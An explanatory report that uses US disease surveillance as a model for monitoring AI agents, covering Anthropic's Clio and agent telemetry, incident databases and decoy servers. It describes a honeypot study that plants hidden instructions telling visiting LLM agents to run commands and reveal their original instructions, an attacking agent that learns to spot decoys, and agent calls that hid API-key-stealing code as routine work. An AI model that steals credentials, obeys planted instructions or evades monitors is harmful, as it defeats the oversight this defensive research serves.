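# Disease surveillance as a model for two-tier early warning about AI agents

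## How disease surveillance works in two tiers

Disease surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of health data so that health departments can notice outbreaks early and respond to them. In the United States, it has two tiers that operate at the same time. In the first, officials watch pooled data that don't identify anyone, such as the number of people who came to emergency departments with a fever yesterday or the amount of influenza virus in a city's sewage. In the second, they identify particular people under a stated legal authority and follow up with them. For example, a doctor who diagnoses measles must by law report the patient to the health department, whose staff then look for everyone the patient may have infected.

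State and local health departments do most disease surveillance. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, runs shared computer platforms, sets data standards and publishes national figures.

### From a stomach ache to a daily count

Syndromic surveillance means counting the symptoms that staff record before anyone has made a diagnosis. Interest in it grew after the anthrax letters of 2001, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Syndromic Surveillance* (2025). Its main advantage is speed. A laboratory report of influenza or COVID-19 can take days or weeks to arrive, and a new disease may have no laboratory test.

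Introductory slides from the State of Oregon (2025) describe a patient who develops diarrhoea, fever and cramps after dinner and tells emergency-department staff, "My stomach hurts!" Staff type those words, or similar ones, into a field called the chief complaint. The hospital's computer then sends a message to the state or local health department, or to a health information exchange, which moves medical records between hospitals and other users. *Syndromic Surveillance*, a guide from Tarrant County, Texas, lists what the message may contain: the patient's age, sex, race, ethnicity and ZIP code; the hospital and the time of the visit; the chief complaint, triage notes, temperature, travel history and pregnancy status; and later the discharge diagnosis and whether the patient died. The list does not include the patient's name, street address or date of birth.

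Health departments and exchanges pass these messages to the BioSense Platform, the cloud system at the centre of CDC's National Syndromic Surveillance Program (NSSP). A program called ESSENCE analyses them. *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)* (Burkom, Loschen and colleagues, 2021), written by the program's developers at Johns Hopkins University, describes the steps. The software removes duplicate records and adds new information to old ones. A component called the Chief Complaint Processor then expands abbreviations, corrects some misspellings and assigns the visit to a syndrome by searching for keywords, each with a positive or negative weight. A record with "nausea" or "vomiting" goes into the gastrointestinal group, and so does Oregon's stomach ache. Early versions sorted visits by diagnosis code, but hospitals assign those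 codes late and with billing in mind, so the developers soon switched to the free text.

From here on, the patient is one unit in a daily count of gastrointestinal visits in a county or region. Statistical routines compare that count with a baseline, the level expected when nothing unusual is happening, and raise an alarm when the count goes above a threshold. An alarm shows only that the count is unusually high, and its cause is not yet known. The routines ignore low counts because they usually mean that a clinic closed or a data feed broke. An epidemiologist at the health department sees the alarms in a list, next to graphs, maps and pages of detail.

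Burkom and colleagues report that successful users do not base a response on an alarm alone, and find the system more useful for checking a doctor's suspicion, quashing a rumour or following a known outbreak. Some thresholds do lead directly to action. The Virginia Department of Health's *About Syndromic Surveillance* explains that state epidemiologists notify a local health district when gastrointestinal illness crosses a preset level, because that level has proved an early predictor of norovirus. The district can then advise schools and nursing homes without anyone needing to identify individual patients.

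CDC's *About NSSP* lists more than 7,500 contributing health care facilities in all 50 states, the District of Columbia and Guam, up from nearly 6,000 in 2021. They send over 10.2 million messages a day, but the number of patients is lower because a hospital can send updates to the same record. The data are ready for analysis within 24 hours of a visit. CDC says the system covers 85% of US emergency departments. The figure of at least 86% in CDC's *Public Health Data Strategy* is a milestone for 2026, so it is better read as a target than as a measurement.

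CDC describes these records as de-identified before they leave the hospital. The Network for Public Health Law warns that they are unlikely to meet the definition of de-identified in HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, and that some risk of re-identification remains. An exact date, a ZIP code and an age can together identify a resident of a small town. CDC's *PHIN Messaging Guide For Syndromic Surveillance* (2012) also lists a unique patient identifier, a medical record number and a visit number among the data elements a message can include. These numbers mean little to an outsider, but the hospital can use them to look up the patient.

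Usually, the hospital keeps the key that links records to patients' identities, and the health department has to ask for it. States choose differently, though. A rule published by the Illinois General Assembly includes the patient's full name and address in its list of data elements. Health departments also protect patients' identities when they publish data. Virginia, for example, replaces any local count of 1 to 4 with a symbol so that readers cannot identify the only patient in a district.

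### From a sewer to a published level

Wastewater surveillance means testing sewage for traces of disease shed by people connected to the sewer. It detects infections in people who have no symptoms and in people who are ill but never see a doctor. CDC has run the National Wastewater Surveillance System since 2020.

Treatment plant operators sample raw sewage, often by combining many small draws taken over 24 hours. A laboratory concentrates the sample, extracts the genetic material and measures the virus by PCR (polymerase chain reaction, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure). The process can take as little as five to seven days from toilet to result, according to a CDC diagram.

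The record attached to a wastewater sample describes a place. CDC's data dictionary for COVID-19 reporting includes fields for a site code, the counties served, the estimated number of people connected, the date and time of collection, the flow rate, the laboratory methods and the concentration of virus. CDC also instructs laboratories to keep personal information out of the sample ID. Another field records whether the sewage comes from a single institution or building, which matters because a sample from one dormitory comes much closer to identifying a person than a sample from a city. In a city sample, the sewer has already mixed everyone's waste together, and no hospital or laboratory has a list that could link it back to individuals.

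CDC turns the concentration into a published score, the wastewater viral activity level. CDC's *Using the Wastewater Viral Activity Level* sets out the calculation. Analysts first group results by virus, site and laboratory method, put them on a logarithmic scale, and cap extreme readings at the 99th percentile. For each site they then find a baseline: the value that is higher than 10% of the site's readings over the past two years. The score for a sample is

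(current level − baseline) ÷ standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how much readings at that site normally vary. CDC averages the scores for each week and sorts them into five categories from very low to very high, with separate cut-offs for each virus. A score of 10 is moderate for influenza A, high for COVID-19 and very high for RSV, a common respiratory virus. The state figure is the median of its sites, and the national figure is the median of the states and territories.

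The published level therefore compares a town with its own quietest weeks. A town where the virus never dies down will have a high baseline, so its score will understate how much virus is circulating. CDC also revised the category cut-offs in August 2026 to reflect the latest two years of data. As the statistician Sharon Lohr pointed out in *CDC Wastewater Viral Activity Level Maps*, some states that the earlier COVID-19 categories would have put at "moderate" now appear as "low".

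About 1,500 sites report to the national wastewater surveillance system each week, according to one CDC page. The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance* reported more than 1,300 sites in January 2026, serving 147 million people, or somewhat over two-fifths of the population. The data come from state and local health departments, a commercial testing contract and an academic partnership. CDC publishes results for influenza A, COVID-19, RSV, measles, avian influenza A (H5) and monkeypox. Most state programmes depend entirely on federal money, and the administration has proposed cutting the national budget from about $125 million a year to about $25 million.

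### Named cases and their contacts

A notifiable disease is one that state law requires doctors or laboratories to report to health authorities, usually with the patient's name. Each state keeps its own list. Virginia's health department says that syndromic surveillance does not replace these reports. COVID-19 stopped being nationally notifiable in January 2025, and Georgia then dropped its requirement to report individual cases but kept tracking the virus in sewage (Georgia NWSS, 2026). Georgia's COVID-19 surveillance is now mostly in the first tier.

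Privacy law allows for the duty to report. HIPAA permits disclosure to public health authorities, and California's medical confidentiality act lets health care providers give information to a local health department for surveillance, investigations and interventions, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. States can also order an infectious person to isolate or an exposed person to quarantine, and the federal government has a similar power over people who enter the country or cross state lines. These powers are strong, but each applies to a purpose set in advance by law.

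Reports used to arrive by phone and fax, but hospitals are moving to electronic case reporting, which generates the report automatically from the patient's health record. CDC's goal for 2026 is for half of all hospitals to use it, so the named tier is still less automated than the pooled one.

Once a report arrives, health department staff begin contact tracing. They interview the patient about recent days to find people the patient may have infected, then call those people to ask about symptoms and offer tests.

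An outbreak in Mesa County, Colorado, in August 2025 shows both tiers at work within a few days of each other. *Wastewater Surveillance for Measles Virus During a Measles Outbreak* (Jensen, Gidfar and colleagues, 2026) reports that on August 9 the state laboratory found a trace of measles virus in a sample taken on August 4 at a plant serving 90,000 residents. The county had reported no measles that year. On August 11 a second sample showed 944,000 gene copies per litre, the highest reading since the state began testing in May. The local health agency learned of it that day and, with no known patient to contact, began planning for extra staff in case one turned up.

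Two days later the agency heard of a suspected case in an unvaccinated patient aged 10 to 19, who had fallen ill on August 7. A co-worker of that patient became the second case on August 15. Once investigators knew who these two patients were, they followed 225 household and health-care contacts and found five more cases. The sewage result had come two days before the first case report, or four days counting from the faint first result.

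Colorado learned of the likely source only in October, when officials in another state reported that an ill Mesa County family had exposed people at a family gathering. Three family members had sought care in late July. Clinic staff took specimens for measles testing, but the request was dropped after one of them tested positive for strep, at a time when measles reagents were short nationwide. The family's infections explain the virus in the early August sewage samples. Those samples had correctly indicated measles, but officials found the family only by tracing who had exposed whom.

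Health agencies can act on a named report without waiting for a signal from the pool. Three months earlier, on May 20, CDC had told Colorado about one diagnosed passenger who had flown into Denver and passed through its airport while infectious. The outbreak that followed, described in *Measles Outbreak Associated with an Infectious Traveler* (2026), included nine secondary cases. Each tier can also miss cases that the other finds. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* reports that in Wisconsin in early 2026, the standard test found no measles virus in eight sewage samples taken while a patient with confirmed measles was isolating at home. In Oregon, researchers tested stored sewage from a community that does not readily seek health care and found measles in samples from about ten weeks before the first reported cases, according to The Independent.

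In practice, the two tiers also overlap. The Florida Department of Health's *ESSENCE-FL* (2026) credits the state's version of ESSENCE with identifying over 2,200 reportable disease cases in 2025, and with 14% of all the dengue reported in Florida. The system emails epidemiologists a daily list of "Visits of Interest", which they can investigate one by one. Florida thus uses the same data both to spot trends and to find individual patients. The department does not separate out the cases that doctors would have reported anyway, so the 2,200 figure does not measure how many cases the state would otherwise have missed.

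A pooled signal can lead directly to names if somebody has a list of who was in the pool. The US National Academies' report *Increasing the Utility of Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which SARS has re-emerged in south-eastern China and officials test the toilet waste of direct flights from the region. One aircraft tests positive. Epidemiologists obtain the flight manifest, contact the passengers, ask them for voluntary samples and advise them all to quarantine for 14 days. Two adults travelling together turn out to be infected. This works because the pool is one aircraft and the airline knows who was on it, whereas Mesa County had no such list for the 90,000 people on its sewer.

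People are usually identified by name because of a diagnosis. Officials use alarms in pooled data more often to decide where to look more closely, whom to warn and how many staff to have ready.

### Watching AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as browsers, code and other people's services. The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent and gives it a task, such as a shop owner who has one compare suppliers' prices and place orders. The provider is the company that runs the model the agent is built on and can see the traffic sent to it. Usage telemetry is the provider's records and statistics on how people use its models. An agent identifier is a credential or label that links an agent's actions to an account or operator.

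Monitoring AI agents resembles disease surveillance fairly closely. A provider is in roughly the hospital's position because it sees each session and has the account records. Counts from its telemetry, such as the number of sessions in which agents scan other people's computers for weaknesses, would correspond to syndrome counts. A website that sees agents arrive from many providers, without knowing whose they are, is more like the treatment plant. An agent identifier would work much like a medical record number, which is of little use without access to the records but lets anyone who has them find the person it belongs to.

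A two-tier system for AI agents would monitor them through pooled data and identify one only for cause. It would need an escalation trigger, the condition that must hold before anyone moves from pooled data to identifying a person or agent. It would also need alarms worth following up, which is usually measured by positive predictive value, the share of alarms that turn out to be real events. Public health offers a working precedent for both tiers, but it doesn't always wait for a pooled alarm before identifying someone. A single diagnosis is enough for measles, so a rule that no agent could be identified until a pooled alarm had sounded would be stricter than the measles rule.

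The two tiers stay separate in large part because different institutions hold the data. The hospital has the names, and the health department has the counts. An AI provider has both, so any separation would have to come from rules inside the company or from an outside body that receives only the counts.

Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, already borrows from epidemiology, proposing that institutions look for risk in patterns in the advice AI systems give, without trying to understand the models' internal workings. The precedents are John Snow, who identified contaminated water as a source of disease without knowing the bacterium responsible, and the studies that linked smoking to lung cancer decades before anyone understood the molecular mechanism. In this framework, a language model acting as judge reduces each exchange between a professional and an AI system to eight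 fields, including the task, the recommendation, the reasons given for it, scores for how well the recommendation fits the institution's policy and how well the evidence supports the reasons, and whether the professional overrode the advice.

This concept paper offers little evidence so far. On a small published set of exchanges, the judge reproduced its own scores in a second run, but later studies would have to test whether the scores predict harm. Tempest-Walters also calls the framework analogous to epidemiology rather than a form of it, since the measuring instrument and the thing it measures are both AI systems. For agents, the framework would supply at most part of a first tier, because it covers professionals who consult an AI system in areas such as medicine and lending, where an accountable person reviews the advice, and none of its eight fields records who started the system.

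## Choosing what to count when the population is AI agents

Health departments built their first tier on systems that already existed. Hospitals were recording chief complaints for their own purposes, and sewers were carrying a whole town's waste to one plant. For AI agents, the four main candidates are providers' usage telemetry, incident databases that collect news reports of harm involving AI systems, reports from organisations that agents attack, and sensors that researchers can put on the open internet. One such sensor is a decoy server, which has no real users, so almost anything that tries to log in to it is a scanner or an attacker.

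Each of these sources produces counts, which need a denominator, the total to divide by. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count of AI incidents combines three things: how readily people report incidents, how widely people use the system, and how often the system does harm per use. A rising count could come from any of them.

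As an example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The share of harmful conversations fell from 60% in 2024 to about 33% in 2025, even though their number rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, because the total number of conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. When the researchers allowed for that uncertainty, only 58.6% of their model's weight was on the conclusion that use was growing while harm per conversation was falling.

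For AI agents, the denominator of a rate could be the number of accounts, sessions or tool calls. A tool call is a single request by a model to use a tool, for example to run code or send an email.

| Signal | Whose activity it pools | What it misses | How fast it arrives | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider usage clusters | Users of one provider's models | Other providers, models people run on their own computers, customers the provider leaves out, rare events | Quickly for the provider; months later for everyone else | Conversations, tool calls or accounts, which the provider can count |
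| Incident databases | AI systems whose failures reached the press | Minor, private or unnoticed harm | Days to many months | None, unless someone else measures use |
| Reports from attacked organisations | Agents whose attacks a victim noticed | Failed and undetected attacks | After the victim has found and investigated the attack | Attempted attacks, which nobody can count |
| Decoy servers | Anyone who connects to a decoy | Attacks on chosen targets, agents that avoid decoys | Almost at once | All connections to the decoys |

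### Clio and the counting of conversations

Anthropic built Clio, a system for finding patterns in how people use its Claude models without having staff read the conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

Clio starts with a sample of conversations, usually a random one. A language model reads each conversation and records a few attributes, such as the topic and the language, and ordinary software adds simple ones such as the number of turns. Clio then converts each topic summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm groups nearby embeddings into a preset number of clusters, often thousands. Another model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and a description. Finally, Clio groups the clusters under broader headings, and analysts browse them as a map or a tree. Tamkin and colleagues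 estimate that a run over 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

In one example from a public dataset, a user asked for a caption to promote a short video about marketing for small businesses. Clio put the request in a cluster called "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", which it placed under a heading about digital marketing. ESSENCE similarly turns "My stomach hurts!" into one more gastrointestinal visit. But ESSENCE sorts visits into syndromes that people defined in advance, while Clio forms its categories from the data and can therefore find uses that nobody thought to look for. A baseline requires counting the same category in the same way every week, so a provider that wanted one would have to hold some of Clio's clusters fixed.

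Clio uses four layers of protection to keep private information from analysts. It instructs the model that summarises each conversation to leave out private details. It then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. It also instructs the model that writes the cluster descriptions to leave out private details. Finally, another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private details. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, to include anything that could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

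Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's privacy layers by using a model to score private information at each stage for 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person or a small group. This fell to about 1.5% after the conversations were summarized, and no cluster description contained any such details. The scoring model had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. These results are good evidence that the layers protect privacy, but they don't guarantee it. The researchers could not apply differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person, because Clio's output is free text.

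Tamkin and colleagues also tested whether Clio's clusters reflect what is in the conversations. They had Claude write 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages, spread over 20 known categories such as financial planning. Clio sorted the chats into clusters without seeing the categories, then matched each cluster to the best fit from the list of 20. It put 94% of the chats in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

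A second test in the same paper is more relevant to early warning. It used 19,488 chats on 18 harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, and accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between the categories and partly to Claude's reluctance to deal with such material, which affected both the sorting and the quality of the test chats. Neither test measured how well Clio would handle people who disguise what they want. The categories also averaged about a thousand chats each, so the tests could not show whether Clio would notice a handful of chats on one subject.

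### What Clio does in safety mode

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it runs it in a safety mode that keeps clusters of any size and skips the final audit that removes clusters containing private details. Staff can link the results to individual accounts. Anthropic limits access to a small number of authorised people, and a few designated members of its Trust and Safety team can read the conversations in a suspicious cluster. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on a cluster.

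Tamkin and colleagues report three cases of coordinated abuse that this process uncovered:

- Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and working together, and removed them.
- Many accounts were using an identical, complicated prompt to get Claude to take part in sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic says it does not usually remove an account for one violation of this kind, and that it removed these because they were coordinated.
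- Several accounts were producing a large amount of traffic that suggested violations. Staff found that their owners were reselling access to Claude, and removed them.

The first case is the best evidence that pooled data can reveal what individual records don't, because a reviewer reading one conversation at a time would have found nothing wrong. The paper doesn't report when any of the abuse began or when staff noticed it, so outsiders can't judge how early the warning came.

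All three cases involved a lot of similar activity. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare events, such as a single instance of extreme misuse. Safety mode keeps small clusters but doesn't solve this, because k-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, and an unusual one may end up in a large cluster that it only loosely resembles. A laboratory can find measles in the sewage of a town with only a few cases because the PCR test looks for one known genetic sequence. The nearest equivalent for a provider is a classifier, a model trained to flag a known kind of harm.

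Anthropic has used Clio to check its own classifiers of this kind. Across clusters of conversations, the share that the classifiers flagged correlated fairly well (0.71) with a separate model's ratings of how concerning the conversations were. The disagreements revealed errors by the classifiers, which flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

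Safety mode also combines the two tiers in one system. The same run that shows a suspicious pattern leads to the accounts behind it, much as Florida's version of ESSENCE leads to individual visits. Only ordinary Clio, which drops small clusters the way Virginia hides counts of 1 to 4, meets the definition of a first tier. Ordinary Clio protects privacy more strongly, but safety mode is the version that caught the abusers.

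### Counting what agents do

The Clio paper's figures cover people chatting with Claude on Anthropic's own site and exclude business customers. Many agents instead reach the model through the API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send it requests. Anthropic used Clio in October 2024 to watch for problems when it released a model that could operate a computer desktop. It also ran safety checks on some API traffic, but published no results from that traffic at the time.

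Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applies the same kind of privacy-preserving analysis to agents. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API. A Claude model scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk (how much harm would follow if something went wrong) and for autonomy (how independently the agent seemed to be acting). Anthropic then grouped similar calls and left out groups with too few calls or customers.

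Most calls were low-risk, and nearly half were for software engineering. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. In one of the riskiest groups, calls planted hidden code to steal API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach online services, and disguised it as ordinary development work. That group scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. An alarm based on it might well have been false. Anthropic believes that many such calls were tests of how an agent would behave, and it has no reliable way to tell a test from a theft.

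A second difficulty is that Anthropic can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same agent session, so it has to look at each request separately. Suppose an agent lists the files on a server, opens one that holds passwords and then sends a message to an outside address. Each step could be innocent, and only the sequence looks like theft. An emergency department would have the same problem if it recorded a fever, a cough and a rash without knowing whether one patient had all three.

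Counting by tool call also gives more weight to agents that make more calls. An agent that makes 500 calls to finish a job counts 500 times as much in the sample as one that makes a single call. A figure such as 0.8% is therefore a share of actions and does not directly measure the share of agents or operators.

Anthropic does have complete sessions for Claude Code, its own coding agent, so it can measure, for example, how long the agent works before it stops. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and newcomers use the tool differently. This would be a problem for any baseline, since a change in the population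 can shift the signal even if nobody behaves differently.

A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Either sessions or people could serve as the denominator, although the report is about how people use the tool, not harm. Both reports cover one provider, and an operator who switches to another drops out of the data.

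The idea of watching for misuse this way is older than agents. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) proposed that companies selling AI services look for suspicious patterns in their customers' usage. One example was a very high rate of face-recognition requests, which might mean that a customer was watching a whole population. The paper also pointed out that providers already count transactions for billing. A provider of agents could use the same records to total API requests at little extra cost, but they don't show how many agents made the requests.

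### What press reports missed about self-driving cars

Incident databases are the easiest signal for outsiders to use because they are public. The AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 news reports about them in October 2025. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor. Both depend on the press, so they overrepresent dramatic events reported in English relative to slow or private harms.

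In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor for the kind of conversations they had estimated in the millions. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD monitor had 8 and then 77, but most were duplicates or general stories, and removing those left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Databases like these can't show how much harm there is, but they might still show whether it is rising or falling.

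Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested that possibility on self-driving cars, one of the few areas with a better record to compare against. California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report any collision within ten days and the number of miles its vehicles drove autonomously each year. Companies that don't comply face penalties.

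Abraham and colleagues borrowed the idea of epidemic phases from public health and defined six for AI incidents:

1. no evidenced occurrence
2. rare occurrence
3. rapid expansion, with no effective controls
4. endemic and unmitigated, meaning persistently high
5. endemic and mitigated, meaning persistent but contained
6. rare and mitigated

They assigned each month to a phase with fixed rules, based on how the number of incidents compared with the average and whether it was rising. They did this once with the database's press-reported incidents and once with California's mandatory collision reports, over 85 months. (The dates they give for this period, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74 months, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

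The two records put the same month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, which is 13 months out of 85. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The monthly counts were weakly correlated (0.123), and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not produce a statistically significant match.

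The press-based database and California's company reports differ partly because they count different events. A journalist may ignore a scraped bumper that a company has to report. The full database also includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas with a human supervising, which Abraham and colleagues exclude only in a later part of their analysis. These differences also make a press-based count a poor alarm. The database contained no self-driving incidents in 54% of the months compared, while California recorded at least one collision every month. California's figures also changed abruptly three times, and none of these changes appeared in the database. Abraham and colleagues think the likely causes were changes to testing during the pandemic and the suspension of operations by Cruise, a self-driving taxi company.

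The mandatory reports mattered because the companies had to file them whether or not anyone was paying attention. They also arrived sooner than the news reports in the database, which lagged the incident by 170 days on average. The delay curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted implies a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports account for much of that average. But the people running an early-warning system can't know in advance which reports will be late.

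The miles driven mattered because they made it possible to distinguish a growing number of cars from more dangerous driving. The number of incidents in the database stayed about flat between late 2020 and late 2024 while the cars drove more, so the number of incidents per mile appeared to fall. That decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274).

Abraham and colleagues argue that incident databases become more useful when experts read the reports. The researchers read reports themselves and identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023 as the points when the risk in California changed. This shows that incident reports can explain a change. It is weaker evidence that experts could spot one as it happens, because the researchers already knew what happened next.

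Abraham and colleagues also looked at deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video of real people that AI generates. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, and there is no equivalent of California's reports. As a stand-in denominator, they used the number of "stars" that users had given eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where developers share code, with older stars counting for less. They also adjusted for public attention, using Google searches for the word "deepfake". The adjusted signal rose sharply in March 2022, a year before the raw count did, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The result held when they changed their model's settings.

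A stable result may still be wrong. A star shows that someone liked a program, but it is a poor guide to how many deepfakes people made with it, and the count leaves out commercial services. Abraham and colleagues could discover that the press-based signal for self-driving cars was wrong, but they had no independent record against which to check the deepfake count.

The deepfake case also shows that an alarm does little good when nobody can act on it. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber stopped all its autonomous driving and regulators investigated, because a known company ran a known fleet. Deepfake programs, by contrast, had already spread to anonymous users around the world. Agents that run on a provider's model are more like the cars, since the provider has the records and can suspend the account, while agents that run on a downloaded model are more like the deepfakes.

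### Reports from the organisations that agents attack

Reports from victims resemble notifiable-disease reports more than pooled counts, because each one describes a single event. They can contain details that no other signal has, such as what the agent took and how it got in. But a victim has to discover the attack first, and may not be able to tell whether an AI agent or a person with ordinary hacking software carried it out.

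The denominator is the main problem. Mengesha and colleagues found that their method works badly for deliberate harm, because attackers don't announce what they are doing and failed attacks go unreported. They could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, and they managed it for voice-cloning fraud only by dividing by a general population figure, although they needed the number of people fraudsters had targeted.

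If a fixed group of organisations all agreed, or were legally required, to report successful attacks, dividing the number of attacks by the number of organisations would give a rate that didn't rise just because more victims had started coming forward. This rate would still leave out failed attacks, which could give the earliest warning.

### Decoy servers

Decoy servers, or honeypots, record failed attacks. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) set up deliberately vulnerable servers at ten internet addresses in several countries to look for AI agents among the automated traffic that constantly tests computers on the internet for weak passwords. To attract visitors, they gave some of them sensitive-sounding names, such as one that suggested an Israeli defence agency, and listed them on search engines that hackers use to find targets.

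To tell AI agents from simple bots, Reworr and Volkov hid instructions in the text that their server displayed. In the welcome message, for example, they told any language model reading it to run a meaningless command before continuing. A simple bot just follows its script, but an agent may obey. If a visitor obeyed, the server prompted it to reveal its original instructions. A human attacker could also obey, so the researchers measured response times as well. In their tests, agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type.

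Over about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, and eight of them looked like AI agents. That is about one in a million attempts, but the share of attackers could be different because one bot can try thousands of times. The true number of agents could also be lower or higher than eight. Reworr and Volkov describe one visitor that replied at an agent's speed and another that often took more than ten seconds and was probably human. An agent that ignored the hidden instructions would have looked like a simple bot, so the servers may have missed some.

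Decoys deliver results almost at once, and Reworr and Volkov published theirs on a live dashboard. But their servers exposed only a remote login service, and they would have missed attackers targeting a particular company or government. Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), one attacking agent recognised common decoys 97% of the time when its instructions listed what to look for, and 19% of the time when they didn't.

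### The signal closest to sewage

People contribute to sewage surveillance just by living in a town. They can't opt out, and their samples arrive already mixed with everyone else's. Of the four signals, decoy servers come closest to this. They can record agents run by operators whose contracts keep their data out of the provider's analysis, and agents running on downloaded models that no provider monitors. The decoy's owner gets an internet address and a log of what the visitor did, but no customer account.

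Unlike a sewer, which everybody uses, a decoy gets only visitors who are looking for a way in. Decoys are therefore no use for monitoring agents that cause harm while doing ordinary work, such as one that deletes a customer's files by mistake. Eight detections in three months are also too few for a baseline. Reworr and Volkov planned to add decoy websites, databases and email services, which would bring in a wider range of agents.

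Provider telemetry captures more activity than decoys do, and most customers contribute to it without doing anything. However, Anthropic excludes trusted organisations that have an agreement under which it doesn't retain their data. The provider can also trace each record to an account, as a hospital can trace a record to a patient, whereas a sewage sample mixes material from many people.

Provider counts are still the best base for a first tier, because only they have both enough activity to set a baseline and a denominator that providers already measure. Decoys would be most useful for detecting agents that providers can't see. A large, fixed set of decoys could report suspected agents per million connections each week. If that rate rose while every provider's own figures stayed flat, there would be reason to suspect that the activity was coming from outside those providers.

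## Setting the alarm threshold

Daily counts of flagged agent sessions go up and down for ordinary reasons, so a provider setting an alarm has to decide how far a count must rise before someone looks into it. If the threshold is too low, staff spend their time on chance fluctuations, and if it is too high, they miss real surges or learn of them late.

Suppose a provider tracks 500 series of flagged sessions. Each series counts one kind of activity, such as agents scanning other people's computers for weaknesses, and averages 100 sessions a day. If the sessions arrive independently and at a steady rate, the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the mean, here 10. The provider sets the alarm at 130, three standard deviations above the mean.

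### What an alarm at 130 catches

On a normal curve, 0.135% of days lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. A single series would therefore produce a false alarm about once in two years. Across all 500 series, the provider should expect

500 × 0.00135 ≈ 0.7 false alarms a day

or about five a week.

Suppose a criminal group starts using agents for scanning and adds 10 sessions to one series in a day. The expected count for that day is then 110, with a standard deviation of about 10.5. The threshold is still 1.9 standard deviations above that, so the chance of an alarm is only about 3%. If the group adds 40 sessions, the expected count is 140 and the chance of an alarm rises to about 80%.

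An alarm's value to the person who receives it also depends on how often surges happen. Suppose that one 40-session surge, lasting a day, hits one of the 500 series every 100 days. Over those 100 days the provider will get about 68 false alarms and, on average, 0.8 real ones, so the positive predictive value is 0.8 ÷ 68.3, or about 1%.

Wieland, Brownstein and colleagues, in *Automated real time constant-specificity surveillance for disease outbreaks*, give the general formula:

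PPV = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Sensitivity is the share of real events that set off the alarm. Specificity is the share of ordinary days without an alarm. The prior probability, p, is the chance that an event is under way in a given series on a given day. In the example, sensitivity is 0.8, specificity is 0.99865 and p is 1 in 50,000. The alarm goes off on about one ordinary day in 740, and there are nearly 50,000 ordinary days for every day with an event, so most alarms are false.

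Public health has the same problem with bioterrorism. In *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, guidance written for CDC, Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues warn that the predictive value of an alarm will stay near zero as long as attacks are extremely unlikely. Lowering the threshold reduces it further. Health departments tolerate the false alarms partly because the same alarms also detect influenza and food poisoning. An AI provider could likewise justify more alarms if they also detected fraud or faulty software.

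The table shows what happens if the provider moves the threshold.

| Alarm at | False alarms a day, 500 series | Chance of catching 10 extra sessions | Chance of catching 40 extra sessions | Positive predictive value for 40-session surges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 11 | 17% | 95% | 0.08% |
| 130 | 0.7 | 3% | 80% | 1.2% |
| 140 | 0.016 (one in 63 days) | 0.2% | 50% | 24% |

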